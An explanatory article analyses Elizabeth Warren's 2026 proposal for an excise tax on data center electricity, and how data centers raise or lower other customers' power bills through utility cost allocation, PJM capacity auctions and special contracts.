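# Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the electricity used by AI data centers

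## What Warren proposed

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, proposed in May 2026 that the federal government tax the energy that data centers use, and that larger data centers pay more. She made the proposal in a Time magazine op-ed, "Why We Need to Tax AI", alongside several broader ideas for taxing corporations and the rich. The op-ed covers the energy tax in one paragraph and does not specify a rate.

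### Data centers, excise taxes and the price of power

A data center is a building full of computers that store, process and send data. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a Good Jobs First study of state subsidies for the industry, calls these buildings "windowless warehouses" and puts the cost of a "hyperscale" one at half a billion dollars or more. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that build and run data centers on the largest scale. An AI data center is one whose computers train AI models or run them for users. The line between AI data centers and others is loose because the same company, and sometimes the same building, may also handle email, video and bank records.

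The industry usually gives a data center's size in megawatts, a measure of how fast it uses electricity. A megawatt-hour is one megawatt used for an hour, or 1,000 of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. That is about as much as 100,000 homes use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*, and works out to 8,760 kilowatt-hours per home. Warren also used the comparison with 100,000 households two weeks before the op-ed, in a post on X quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026). Some planned sites are far bigger. Meta expects one in Louisiana to draw 4,500 megawatts, roughly four times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary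 of Time's reporting.

An excise tax is a tax on a particular good or activity, in this case electricity use, rather than on income or wealth. Americans already pay federal excises on gasoline, diesel, tires and heavy trucks. The tax base is the quantity to which the rate applies, which is gallons for gasoline and would most naturally be kilowatt-hours for a data center. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a House bill from another Democrat, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Techstrong.it calculated that a 100-megawatt site running all year would owe about $8.76 million at that rate.

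A company owes an excise tax whether or not it makes a profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator catalogue of options that includes a tax on data center electricity. Raising the corporate tax rate would not affect those three companies for now, but an electricity tax would apply from the first day to any data center they run themselves.

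Much of the dispute over data centers and household bills depends on the difference between wholesale and retail electricity prices. The wholesale price is what generators charge utilities and other suppliers. The retail rate is what a customer pays per kilowatt-hour, and it covers generation, the grid and other charges. Because the wholesale price makes up only part of the retail rate, an increase in the wholesale price raises a household's bill by a smaller percentage. For example, if wholesale power accounts for 6 cents of a 16-cent retail rate and the wholesale price doubles, the retail rate rises by 37.5%, to 22 cents, assuming the other charges stay the same.

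### The op-ed of 27 May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reprinted the full op-ed in *Warren for TIME* (2026) on the day Time published it. Warren begins with inequality, citing technology executives who have warned that AI could create a "permanent underclass" and criticizing companies that lay off workers in AI's name. She then writes that AI data centers are "jacking up utility bills" and that families near large ones have seen electricity costs rise by as much as 267% in five years, though that figure may reflect wholesale rather than retail prices. She concedes that some of the executives' predictions about automation may be hyperbole. But she worries that even if only some of the job losses happen, families will lose their health insurance as well as their pay, since so many Americans get insurance through an employer.

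Warren then says regulators should guard against AI-enabled cyberattacks, deal with AI's growing demand for energy so that utility bills don't "skyrocket", and look harder at the private lenders who finance AI deals. She turns to taxes only after this, saying that any response "must also tackle our rigged tax code".

Warren first criticizes how the tax code treats workers and machines. Companies pay payroll taxes on the people they employ and receive tax breaks for the technology they buy, so she concludes that the law encourages them to replace workers with machines. The largest of these breaks is "100% bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year the equipment goes into service. The Republican tax law of 2025 made it permanent, as Almazora (2026) explains in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Meta's federal income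 tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025 on roughly the same profit, though this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from depreciation. Warren describes the imbalance as a tax penalty for hiring and a tax break for buying equipment, which is a little too strong. Companies ordinarily deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so an immediate write-off mostly treats equipment like wages under the income tax, and the remaining imbalance comes from the payroll tax.

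To correct the tilt, Warren wants higher taxes on corporations and on capital gains (the profit from selling assets such as shares), fewer loopholes, and a stronger version of the minimum tax that very large corporations already face. She also wants a wealth tax, arguing that AI billionaires hold their fortunes in stock and pay no income tax on it until they sell.

Last, Warren calls for a "reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" as a way of "going to the source". She writes that with this tax, families "could recoup some of the gains of AI" while the country stays competitive. She says a well-designed tax would "focus on the companies that can afford it" and grow with AI's impact, so that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". She calls the tax a start and says the country should also consider "even bigger and bolder" taxes on AI, but she does not describe them.

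### What the op-ed leaves open

The most obvious gap in the proposal is the lack of a tax rate. A "reasonable" tax could be a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour or five cents, which is fifty times as much.

It is also unclear whether "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" in Warren's op-ed means a flat rate or one that rises with size. Under a flat rate, larger sites would pay more because they use more electricity. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt site running all year would owe $87.6 million, ten times the bill of a 100-megawatt site. Warren may instead have in mind a rate that rises with size, as income tax rates rise with income. If the law charged 1 cent on the first 100 megawatts of a site's use and 2 cents on the rest, the larger site would owe about $166 million, or nineteen times as much as the smaller one. The op-ed also gives no threshold below which a data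 center would be exempt. The Salinas bill sets one at 1 megawatt, which Techstrong.it notes is low enough to include data centers that ordinary businesses run for their own use.

Taxing large buildings can also conflict with taxing rich companies. Warren writes that trillion-dollar companies control or operate the majority of AI data centers. The rest belong to smaller companies, and a tax based only on building size would charge a small company with one huge site more than a trillion-dollar company with a single mid-sized one. A tax aimed at rich companies would need a different test, such as revenue or total electricity use across all of a company's sites.

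Warren's paragraph first refers to "AI data centers" but then proposes taxing data centers in general. The lawmakers who have had to write a definition have not tried to separate the two. Salinas's bill covers any facility above the threshold that mainly contains equipment to process, store or transmit digital information. Virginia began taxing data center electricity in July 2026, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) applies to buildings that mainly serve to store, manage and process digital data in one place. Both definitions would include data centers that do no AI work, such as those that store bank records.

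The op-ed does not address a practical problem with on-site generation, the power a data center produces for itself. If the tax covered only electricity from the grid, an operator could avoid it by installing gas turbines. Salinas's bill prevents this by taxing both, according to her press release on Capitol Releases. But a utility cannot meter and bill for power it did not sell, so someone else has to report it. Warren does not say who would collect the tax, whether the utility or the operator. Federal officials have also lacked basic figures on data centers' energy use. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, announced its first mandatory survey of that use only in April 2026, in response to a request from Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy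 Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

Even the tax base is somewhat unclear. Broadband Breakfast guessed that the tax would fall on hyperscale data centers "on a per-kilowatt basis". A per-kilowatt tax would be charged on capacity, so a site would owe the full amount even if half its computers were idle. Warren referred to "energy used", which suggests a tax on kilowatt-hours, and possibly on fuel burned on site too.

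Warren appears to have introduced no bill for the energy tax since May and to have named no rate. When Almazora described her plan at the end of September, the op-ed was still the source for it. Almazora's article was prompted by letters in which Warren and two other Democrats asked Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, about their tax deductions and lobbying. A report that Warren co-authored came out in October, at the end of a Senate inquiry into technology companies, and Popli (2026) covered it in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers*. By contrast, the wealth tax bill that Warren reintroduced in March 2026 specifies a rate of 2% a year and a threshold of $50 million in net worth.

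Other Democrats have meanwhile gone further on data centers. Salinas introduced her bill in August, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon released a draft federal tax in October, along with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). Warren also sits on that committee, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Elizabeth Warren Demands AI Legislation Include Tax* (2026), and could press her own version there.

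On 9 November, after the op-ed, Warren was among 25 senators who opposed advancing a bill with a provision to make AI companies and data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements their sites need, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. The vote was procedural, and the bill is broad, aimed largely at speeding up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what she thinks about the provision, and weaker still about the tax, though the headline makes it sound like a reversal.

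### Power bills and the uses of the money

Popular accounts often present the tax as an answer to rising power bills. In May, the Miami Herald told readers that their electricity bill had "probably gone up", partly to power data centers, and then introduced Warren as the senator who wanted to close the gap between them and AI's owners. Readers could easily conclude that the tax would lower their bills.

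In her op-ed, Warren writes that families would "recoup" a share of AI's gains. She would spend the revenue from her tax changes on universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee, and more generous unemployment insurance, but she does not earmark the energy tax for any of these in particular. She proposes no electricity rebate and no payment to people who live near a data center. The op-ed mentions power bills twice, first as a grievance and then in a list of problems for regulators, which comes before the discussion of taxes and is separate from it.

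The energy tax could probably cover only a small part of that list. Salinas's office expects a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to raise about $1.76 billion a year at current consumption, according to Techstrong.it. Split equally among the roughly 130 million US households, that is less than $14 each. A higher rate or growth in the industry would raise more, but the corporate and wealth taxes would have to fund universal health care.

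Much of the spending also depends on a forecast of job losses. Warren writes that "if millions of people lose their jobs to AI", the country will need money for their health care. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank, replied in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that the direst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized". The government would start collecting the tax as soon as it took effect, however many people AI had put out of work.

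### The argument in six premises

Warren does not set out her case step by step, but it comes apart into six claims:

1. Household power bills have risen.
2. Data centers are one cause of the rise.
3. Those who gain most from AI should pay more to the public.
4. A tax on the energy data centers use reaches those people and companies.
5. The money returns to families.
6. The United States stays competitive in AI with the tax in place.

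The first two claims and the third support different policies. If data centers push up other people's bills, the natural remedy is to make them pay the costs they cause, which a change in electricity rates might do without a tax. If the aim is to share the gains from AI, the effect on bills hardly matters, because a data center that raised nobody's bill would still owe the tax. So evidence that data centers have little effect on household bills would remove Warren's most vivid complaint but leave most of her case for the tax intact.

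Warren supports the third claim at the end of the op-ed by arguing that AI learned from human creativity, that federal research money helped pay for it, and that its data centers stand on American land and use a shared grid. Her only support for the fourth claim is the remark about trillion-dollar companies. It needs more, because an owner who can pass the tax on to customers through higher prices has not really paid it.

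The fifth depends on Congress, because revenue from an excise goes to the Treasury and reaches families only if lawmakers vote to spend it on them. Salinas's bill, for example, would split the money equally among five federal funds rather than pay it to households. The funds are for land and water conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways, and loan guarantees for energy projects.

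Warren asserts her claim about competitiveness in half a sentence. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, disagrees. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he told Roll Call, naming China. But another Republican, Hawley, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". The disagreement is hard to settle until the tax has a rate. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, Meta's Louisiana site would owe about $394 million a year if it ran at full power, or 0.8% of its construction cost, which InternetUA puts at $50 billion. At 10 cents, it would owe $3.9 billion a year, and Rounds's warning would deserve much more weight.

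## How a data center changes other customers' bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on how much utilities must spend to serve it, how much of that the data center pays, and whether its demand raises the price of the power everyone else buys.

### From a utility's costs to a household's bill

Four costs make up most of an electricity bill. Generation is the cost of producing the power, including fuel. Capacity is what power plants are paid for being available when demand is highest, whether or not they run. Transmission covers the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and distribution covers the local poles, wires and transformers.

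In most states, utilities own most of the power plants and recover the cost through their rates. In others, such as New Jersey, suppliers buy power on a wholesale market and pass the price on to customers. PJM, which operates the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., runs one such market. Energy made up 60% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, transmission 22% and capacity about 16%, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Customers also pay for local distribution.

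A state utility commission decides how much of these costs each group of customers pays. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard study of utility rates and data centers (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), describes the usual procedure. The utility files its accounts, and the commission approves a total that covers operating expenses plus a profit on the money the utility has invested in plants and wires. In a step called cost allocation, the utility proposes how to divide that total among households, businesses and industry, and the commission accepts or changes the proposal. If households must cover $500 million of the costs and use 4 billion kilowatt-hours, they pay 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on average.

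In principle, each class of customer pays the costs it causes. Households usually pay the highest rates because the utility must run wires to scattered homes that each use little power, while a factory takes a lot of power through one high-voltage connection. So a data center that pays less per kilowatt-hour than a household is not necessarily getting a subsidy.

No agreed method exists for working out which customers cause which costs. A transmission line serves everyone connected to it, and experts hired by industry and by consumer groups will divide its cost differently. Industrial customers can afford lawyers and analysts to argue their side. Ten states elect their utility commissioners, who may favor households as a result, while commissioners appointed by a governor may prefer to please large employers. Courts rarely overturn the commissions' decisions.

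### When more sales lower the rate

Much of a utility's cost is fixed, at least for some years. Its poles and power plants cost about the same whether customers use slightly more or less electricity, so a large new customer can share the expense.

A new data center lowers a utility's average rate if serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the current average, and raises the rate if it costs more. Suppose a utility has $1 billion in annual costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it charges 10 cents for each. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of annual sales, about what a 230-megawatt site uses if it runs all year. If serving it adds $100 million in annual costs, the utility has to recover $1.1 billion from 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the average rate falls to about 9.2 cents. If serving it adds $400 million, the rate rises to about 11.7 cents. The rate stays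 at 10 cents if the added cost is $200 million.

The added cost is likely to be low where the grid has spare power plants and lines. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US retail rates between 2015 and 2024. However, a Georgia Tech paper cited in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found a small average increase in some counties after the first data center arrived. Where the grid is full, the utility has to build more, which has become expensive. Estimates of the capital cost of a new gas plant have risen from $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator.

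The example assumes that every customer pays the same rate. Large customers normally have their own, and then the average no longer shows what happens to everyone else. The other customers have to cover whatever the data center does not pay, spread over their 10 billion kilowatt-hours:

| Cost the data center adds | Rate if everyone pays the same | Others' rate if the data center pays 5 cents | Others' rate if the data center pays 20 cents |
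|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.2 cents | 10 cents | 7 cents |
| $200 million | 10 cents | 11 cents | 8 cents |
| $400 million | 11.7 cents | 13 cents | 10 cents |

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data center that adds $100 million in costs pays exactly $100 million. Other customers still pay 10 cents, even though the average across all customers drops to 9.2 cents. At 4 cents, the data center would pay only $80 million, and the remaining $20 million would raise other customers' rate to 10.2 cents. Household rates can therefore rise while the average rate falls, which is a reason for caution with studies that measure only averages.

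The example also assumes that the utility's original $1 billion in costs stays the same. That is reasonable for a utility with its own plants. But if the utility buys its power on a market and the data center's demand raises the price by one cent per kilowatt-hour, the 10 billion kilowatt-hours it was already buying would cost another $100 million. The other customers would owe that even if the data center paid the full cost of the plants and wires it used.

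### Higher wholesale prices

A market operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, then on more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive. A data center adds to demand day and night, and in some hours the operator has to turn to a more expensive plant to meet it. Martin and Peskoe expect a surge in data center demand to raise prices "at least in the short term" when supply is tight. New plants should eventually bring the price back down, if developers can build them.

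A data center that connects directly to an existing power plant can still raise other customers' bills. If it takes the output of a nuclear plant, the market loses that cheap power and has to replace it with costlier power. PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that checks whether the market is competitive, warned that the impact would be "extreme" if every nuclear plant in the region made such a deal.

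These direct connections have also led to a dispute over delivery charges. Exelon, which owns power lines, estimated that one proposed deal would shift between $58 million and $140 million of those charges to other customers. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, called the shift a "phantom", and its side argued that other customers would not pay more than before but would only miss a reduction. The two companies are measuring from different starting points. In the example above, the disputed amount is the difference between a rate that stays at 10 cents and one that could have fallen to 9.2.

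### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM buys most of its capacity in an annual auction, normally more than three years before the year it will need the plants. It first forecasts that year's peak demand using past use, weather and economic growth, then adjusts the forecast for large new customers that utilities expect. Most of the data center demand in the forecast comes from this adjustment.

PJM then adds a reserve in case plants break down or the weather is worse than usual. It sets the reserve so that demand should exceed supply on no more than about one day in ten years. In the latest auctions, that meant 20% more installed capacity than the forecast peak. PJM also discounts each type of plant for the chance that it won't be available when the grid is short. For example, 100 megawatts of eight-hour batteries recently counted as 70.

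Plant owners offer capacity at the lowest price they would accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first, and every owner whose offer it accepts receives the same price per megawatt, so a small increase in demand can be very expensive. If PJM needs 90 megawatts and owners offer exactly that much at $50 a day or less per megawatt, the daily bill is at most $4,500. If PJM needs one more megawatt and the owner of the next plant asks for $300, the price for all 91 megawatts becomes $300, and the daily bill is $27,300.

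The real auction is less abrupt because PJM pays somewhat less per megawatt as it gets more capacity. PJM's demand curve sets the price at the maximum when supply is 99% of the target, at half the maximum when it is 101.5%, and at zero when it is 106%, according to Lahvis and colleagues. The curve is still steep. The target in the July 2026 auction was about 156,000 megawatts, so a change of only about 3,900 megawatts would move the price from half the maximum to the full maximum. In the previous auction, the forecast of peak demand rose by about 5,250 megawatts in one year, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of them, according to PJM (2025). An increase of that size would be enough to raise the price from half the maximum to the full maximum if supply stayed the same.

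Data centers can therefore raise bills before they open. PJM buys capacity in advance to meet the demand it expects, then charges the customers who are on the grid in the year the capacity covers. Utility Dive reported that the market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones that did not yet exist. Those charges begin in June 2027. If some of the data centers open late, other customers will still pay the price that the forecast helped set. PJM holds smaller auctions later to adjust for changes in the forecast, but the monitor calls the effect of the large auctions already held "irreversible".

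The forecast can count the same data center more than once, because a company in a hurry may ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. PJM has tightened its rules and now counts a new customer of 50 megawatts or more as firm demand only if it has made a financial commitment and has an agreement for service, construction or power supply. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 the market monitor and the state officials who represent ratepayers urged PJM to go further and delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast.

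High prices are meant to encourage developers to build power plants, but existing plants receive them too. Developers are currently struggling to respond because of permits, equipment shortages and doubts about how long the prices will last. They also had less time than usual because PJM held its latest auction only about 23 months before the delivery year. PJM's capacity target rose by about 3,600 megawatts from the previous auction, while new and expanded plants contributed 525 megawatts, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

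The price reached a temporary cap of $325 per megawatt per day in that auction, up from about $29 for the year beginning in June 2024. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts when the whole system peaks, that raises the yearly cost from about $20 to well over $200, if its supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price. Many suppliers don't, because they own plants or signed contracts earlier. The cap stops data centers from pushing the price any higher, but PJM still ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its target. That leaves smaller reserves and more risk, though it doesn't mean PJM will run out of power.

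### Lines and power plants that everyone pays for

Two separate decisions determine how much households pay for new transmission lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the formula that divides a regional line's cost among utilities. Each state commission then decides how its utilities divide their share among customers, usually with a formula that predates the data center boom.

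In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the closure of old power plants and "unprecedented data center load growth", mostly in Virginia. It assigned about half of the cost to Virginia's utilities and about 10%, or $500 million, to Maryland's. Martin and Peskoe found that Maryland's utilities on average charge 66% of transmission costs to households. At that rate, Maryland households will pay roughly $330 million toward projects built largely for data centers in another state.

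A new line can also benefit those households by making the grid more reliable and letting cheaper power through, and PJM uses a computer model of these benefits to divide half of the cost. The benefit is less clear in a July 2024 case, in which Virginia's largest utility asked to build $23 million of equipment for one large data center. Households would pay about half of that under the existing rates, although the state commission's staff concluded that without the data center the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time".

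Federal regulators have not closed this gap. In July 2026, ratepayer advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large customers in PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). State commissions could act without FERC because they decide which customers bear the costs that FERC passes down, but they rarely change their formulas for dividing those costs.

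Data centers can also reduce their share of a cost after the commission has divided it. Utilities often charge large customers for transmission and capacity according to how much power they use in the single hour when the whole region's demand peaks. Suppose a region peaks at 1,000 megawatts, of which a data center uses 200, and has $100 million of transmission costs to recover. The data center owes $20 million. If it guesses the peak hour correctly and runs its own generators to halve what it takes from the grid, it draws 100 of the region's 900 megawatts and owes about $11 million. Other customers pay the $9 million difference, because the lines still cost $100 million. If the data center had promised to cut back, the utility could have planned a smaller system and saved money for all its customers.

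Power plants involve larger sums. Utilities that own plants normally spread the cost over all their customers, on the theory that everyone benefits. Indiana Michigan Power expects data centers to raise peak demand on its system from 2,800 megawatts to 7,000. In December 2025, Warren and two other senators cited the company's $17 billion estimate for new plants and suggested that residential bills would cover such costs (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers' Role*, 2025). But Martin and Peskoe describe $17 billion as the most the company might spend if it built all the plants itself, and the company had proposed that new data centers commit to paying 90% of the cost of the capacity they need. Households would risk paying the rest, and much more if the data centers left early.

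### Special contracts

A utility can also serve a data center under an individually negotiated contract. If the contract price is below the cost of serving the data center, the utility is likely to seek the difference from other customers the next time it raises rates. The utility has reason to offer a low price because technology companies compare prices between states, and winning the customer lets the utility build more and so earn more.

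State commissions usually have to approve these contracts, but Martin and Peskoe doubt that the approval protects anyone. They reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. The utility typically asks to keep the terms confidential, and the commission agrees. Few outsiders take part, because participating is expensive and a single contract affects their bills only indirectly. The commission then has only the utility's claim that it has isolated the cost of serving one customer, although the same utility would admit in a rate case that costs are hard to assign even to a whole class of customers.

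The law varies widely between states. Kansas lets its commission weigh jobs and tax revenue when it approves a special rate, and Mississippi has taken away its commission's power to review data center contracts. Kentucky's commission is stricter. It allows discounts only when the utility has spare generating capacity, limits them to five years, and requires the price to exceed the added cost of serving the customer. It rejected a cryptocurrency company's contract under those rules because it did not believe the utility's forecasts of power prices.

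The best evidence that a utility deliberately shifted costs comes from Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities, which offered a big customer a $325 million discount to keep it from buying from a rival. Internal documents, which came out only because the rival sued, showed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to Duke's other customers. The case shows that a utility may shift costs in the way Martin and Peskoe fear, but it did not involve a data center and provides little evidence of how often data centers benefit. Because the contracts are secret, outsiders cannot add up the subsidies. Martin and Peskoe concede that a data center could be overpaying, though they think a utility that overcharged would attract few data centers.

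### Plants built for demand that never comes

Utilities recover the cost of a power plant over decades, but a data center's plans can change in months. If the company cancels, moves away or finds a way to use less electricity, the utility still has the plant's remaining cost to recover. In an ordinary business, shareholders would take the loss, but regulators often let utilities recover it from their remaining customers.

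Other customers' rates can rise if a utility builds for a data center that never opens. In the earlier example, suppose the utility builds plants and lines that cost $200 million a year, the break-even amount. If the data center opens, everyone still pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it never opens, the utility has to recover $1.2 billion from the original 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and the rate rises to 12 cents.

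Utilities' forecasts give other customers some reason to worry. Oncor, a Texas utility, announced 82,000 megawatts of potential data center demand, about equal to the Texas market's peak demand in 2024. Much of that will probably never appear. Utilities like to show investors large numbers because growth promises profits, and they often decline to name the customers behind them. In letters to technology companies, Warren and her colleagues raised the same concern that other customers would have to pay, especially if the AI boom ended (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Investigate Role of A.I. Data Centers in Rising Electricity Costs*, 2025).

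Some special rates for large customers now protect a utility's other customers by making a data center commit to years of payments before construction starts. But if the data center never opens, customers of neighboring utilities can still lose money. When American Electric Power's Ohio utility proposed such a commitment, neighboring utilities pointed out that the grid operator, PJM, divides part of the cost of regional lines according to each utility's share of demand. If the Ohio data centers never opened, the Ohio utility's share would not grow, and customers elsewhere would pay for lines built to meet its forecast.

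Technology companies have objected to bearing all the risk. In the Indiana case, Amazon argued that the utility wanted to impose "virtually all risks" on data centers while the utility kept the profit from building the plants. Amazon wanted it to buy power on shorter contracts or from PJM's market instead of building. Customers would then pay for fewer abandoned plants, but the utility would buy more of its power at market prices, which data centers are helping to push up.

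## How much data centers have raised household bills

The 267% increase in electricity costs that Warren cites in her op-ed comes from a study of wholesale prices, and household bills have risen far less. Data centers caused part of the increase in household bills in the mid-Atlantic states, probably around $10 a month for a typical household. In much of the rest of the country, the evidence that they have raised bills is weak.

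### The source of the 267% figure

Bloomberg published the study in September 2025. Its reporters looked at wholesale prices at tens of thousands of US locations, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). Each location, called a node, has its own price because crowded power lines can stop cheap electricity from reaching it. Futurism reported that Bloomberg used data from two analytics firms, Grid Status and DC Byte, and found the largest increases within 50 miles of data centers. Baltimore's wholesale price rose by 125%. The 267% increase was at the hardest-hit nodes between April 2020 and April 2025.

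Warren used the figure in letters to technology companies in December 2025, in the op-ed, and in a post on X on 5 June 2026, where she applied it to "your electricity bills". A week later, the fact-checking organization PolitiFact rated that claim "Mostly False" in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026). Warren's office had pointed PolitiFact to CBS News and Fortune, which had made the same mistake. It also sent news reports of bills in Virginia and Maryland, some of which had doubled or tripled over the winter. But some of those reports blamed unusually cold weather as well as data centers. A home with electric heating uses much more power in a cold month, so its bill can double even if the price per kilowatt-hour stays the same.

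Kenneth Gillingham, a Yale economist, told PolitiFact that power supply makes up about 30% to 50% of a household's bill. If supply accounts for 40% of a $100 bill and its cost rises by 267%, the bill becomes $207. Few households would face that increase, because many utilities own power plants or buy under long contracts and so pay the node price for only some of their power. The comparison also starts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, when low demand and cheap natural gas kept wholesale prices unusually low.

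A price increase near a data center does not show that the data center caused it. Comparing prices between places gives a much smaller number. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's charitable arm, cites data that compare areas close to data centers with areas more than 150 miles away. Being close was associated with local wholesale price increases of up to 20%. If supply is 40% of a household's bill, that would add at most 8% to the bill.

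### What households pay

Residential electricity prices have still risen a lot. McCullough gives federal figures for the five years to March 2026, and the last column below adjusts them for inflation, assuming consumer prices rose by about 25% over that period.

| Area | Rise in residential price | Rise after inflation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 14% |
| Washington, D.C. | 94% | 55% |
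| Maryland | 74% | 39% |
| Maine | 73% | 38% |
| New York | 58% | 26% |

Maine has few data centers, but its electricity prices rose almost as much as Maryland's, which makes it harder to blame data centers for the increases. Repairs after the winter storms of 2024 alone cost the average Central Maine Power customer about $20 a month, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the country, yet its average inflation-adjusted electricity price across all customers had been falling until 2025, when it rose. Nationally, residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025.

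The increase looks smaller over a longer period. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federally funded research center, found that the average electricity price across all US customers in 2025, adjusted for inflation, was 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, according to Utility Dive. Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates have risen by 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

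Electricity takes up a smaller share of household income than in most earlier decades, but that share has grown since 2023, especially for the poorest fifth of customers. A third of households earning less than $50,000 a year spend at least 5% of their income on electricity. Washington, D.C., and Maryland are among the four places where the burden has grown most since 2019. Both are in the PJM regional grid, where the case that data centers have raised bills is strongest.

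### The added cost in PJM's auctions

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has estimated how much data centers added to the cost of each of the last four capacity auctions. For the year from June 2025 to May 2026, the estimate is $9.3 billion. That auction cost $14.7 billion in total, up from $2.2 billion the year before, according to Utility Dive. For the year that begins in June 2028, the monitor attributes $6.3 billion to data centers, which brings the total for the four auctions to $29.4 billion, BTW Media reported. The figures for 2026–27 in this table are what remains after subtracting the other three years from the totals:

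| Year, June to May | Auction cost | Added by data centers | Share | Cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | $5.4 billion |
| 2026–27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | $8.8 billion |
| 2027–28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | $9.9 billion |
| 2028–29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | $10.1 billion |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% | $34.2 billion |

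The monitor calculates what each auction would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of its demand forecast, and attributes the difference to data centers. By this method, data centers raised the cost of the first auction by 174%, from $5.4 billion. Most of the added cost comes from data center growth that PJM expects rather than from data centers already running. That expected growth accounted for $21.3 billion of the cost of the first three auctions, according to Utility Dive.

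A temporary cap has limited the price in the last three auctions, so extra demand could not push it any higher. The falling share in the table therefore doesn't mean that data centers need less power. PJM estimated that the 2026–27 price would have been about 18% higher without the cap. The agreement that set the cap also set a price floor, which may also keep the cost higher in the monitor's hypothetical auctions without data centers.

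The method probably overstates the effect somewhat, because it assumes that the supply of power plants would have been the same without data centers. If no data centers had been expected, some owners would have closed old plants and some developers would have built less, so the price would have been higher than the monitor calculates.

Blame is also harder to divide than the table suggests. In the earlier auction example, the 91st megawatt raised the price of all the others from $50 to $300. Removing any megawatt of demand, whether it served a data center or air conditioners, would have brought the price back down, and so would adding a megawatt of cheap supply. The monitor singles out data centers because they account for nearly all the recent growth in demand. That is a sensible way to explain the price change, but it doesn't prove that other customers had no part in it.

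The $9.3 billion works out to about $11.50 a month per household if households pay 40% of it, which is roughly their share of electricity use. PJM serves 67 million people, according to Power Magazine, or about 27 million households at 2.5 people each, so each household would pay about $138 a year. A second method gives a little over $10 a month. A household that draws 2 kilowatts when the whole system peaks would owe about $197 for capacity in 2025–26 at the price that applied in most of PJM, and data centers' 63% share of that is about $125 a year.

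Both results are based on the assumption that the household's supplier bought all its capacity at the auction price. PJM (2026) cautions that not all suppliers do. The $10 estimate is too high for customers of those that don't. It may be too low in the Baltimore area, where the capacity price was $466 per megawatt per day in 2025–26, compared with $270 in most of the region.

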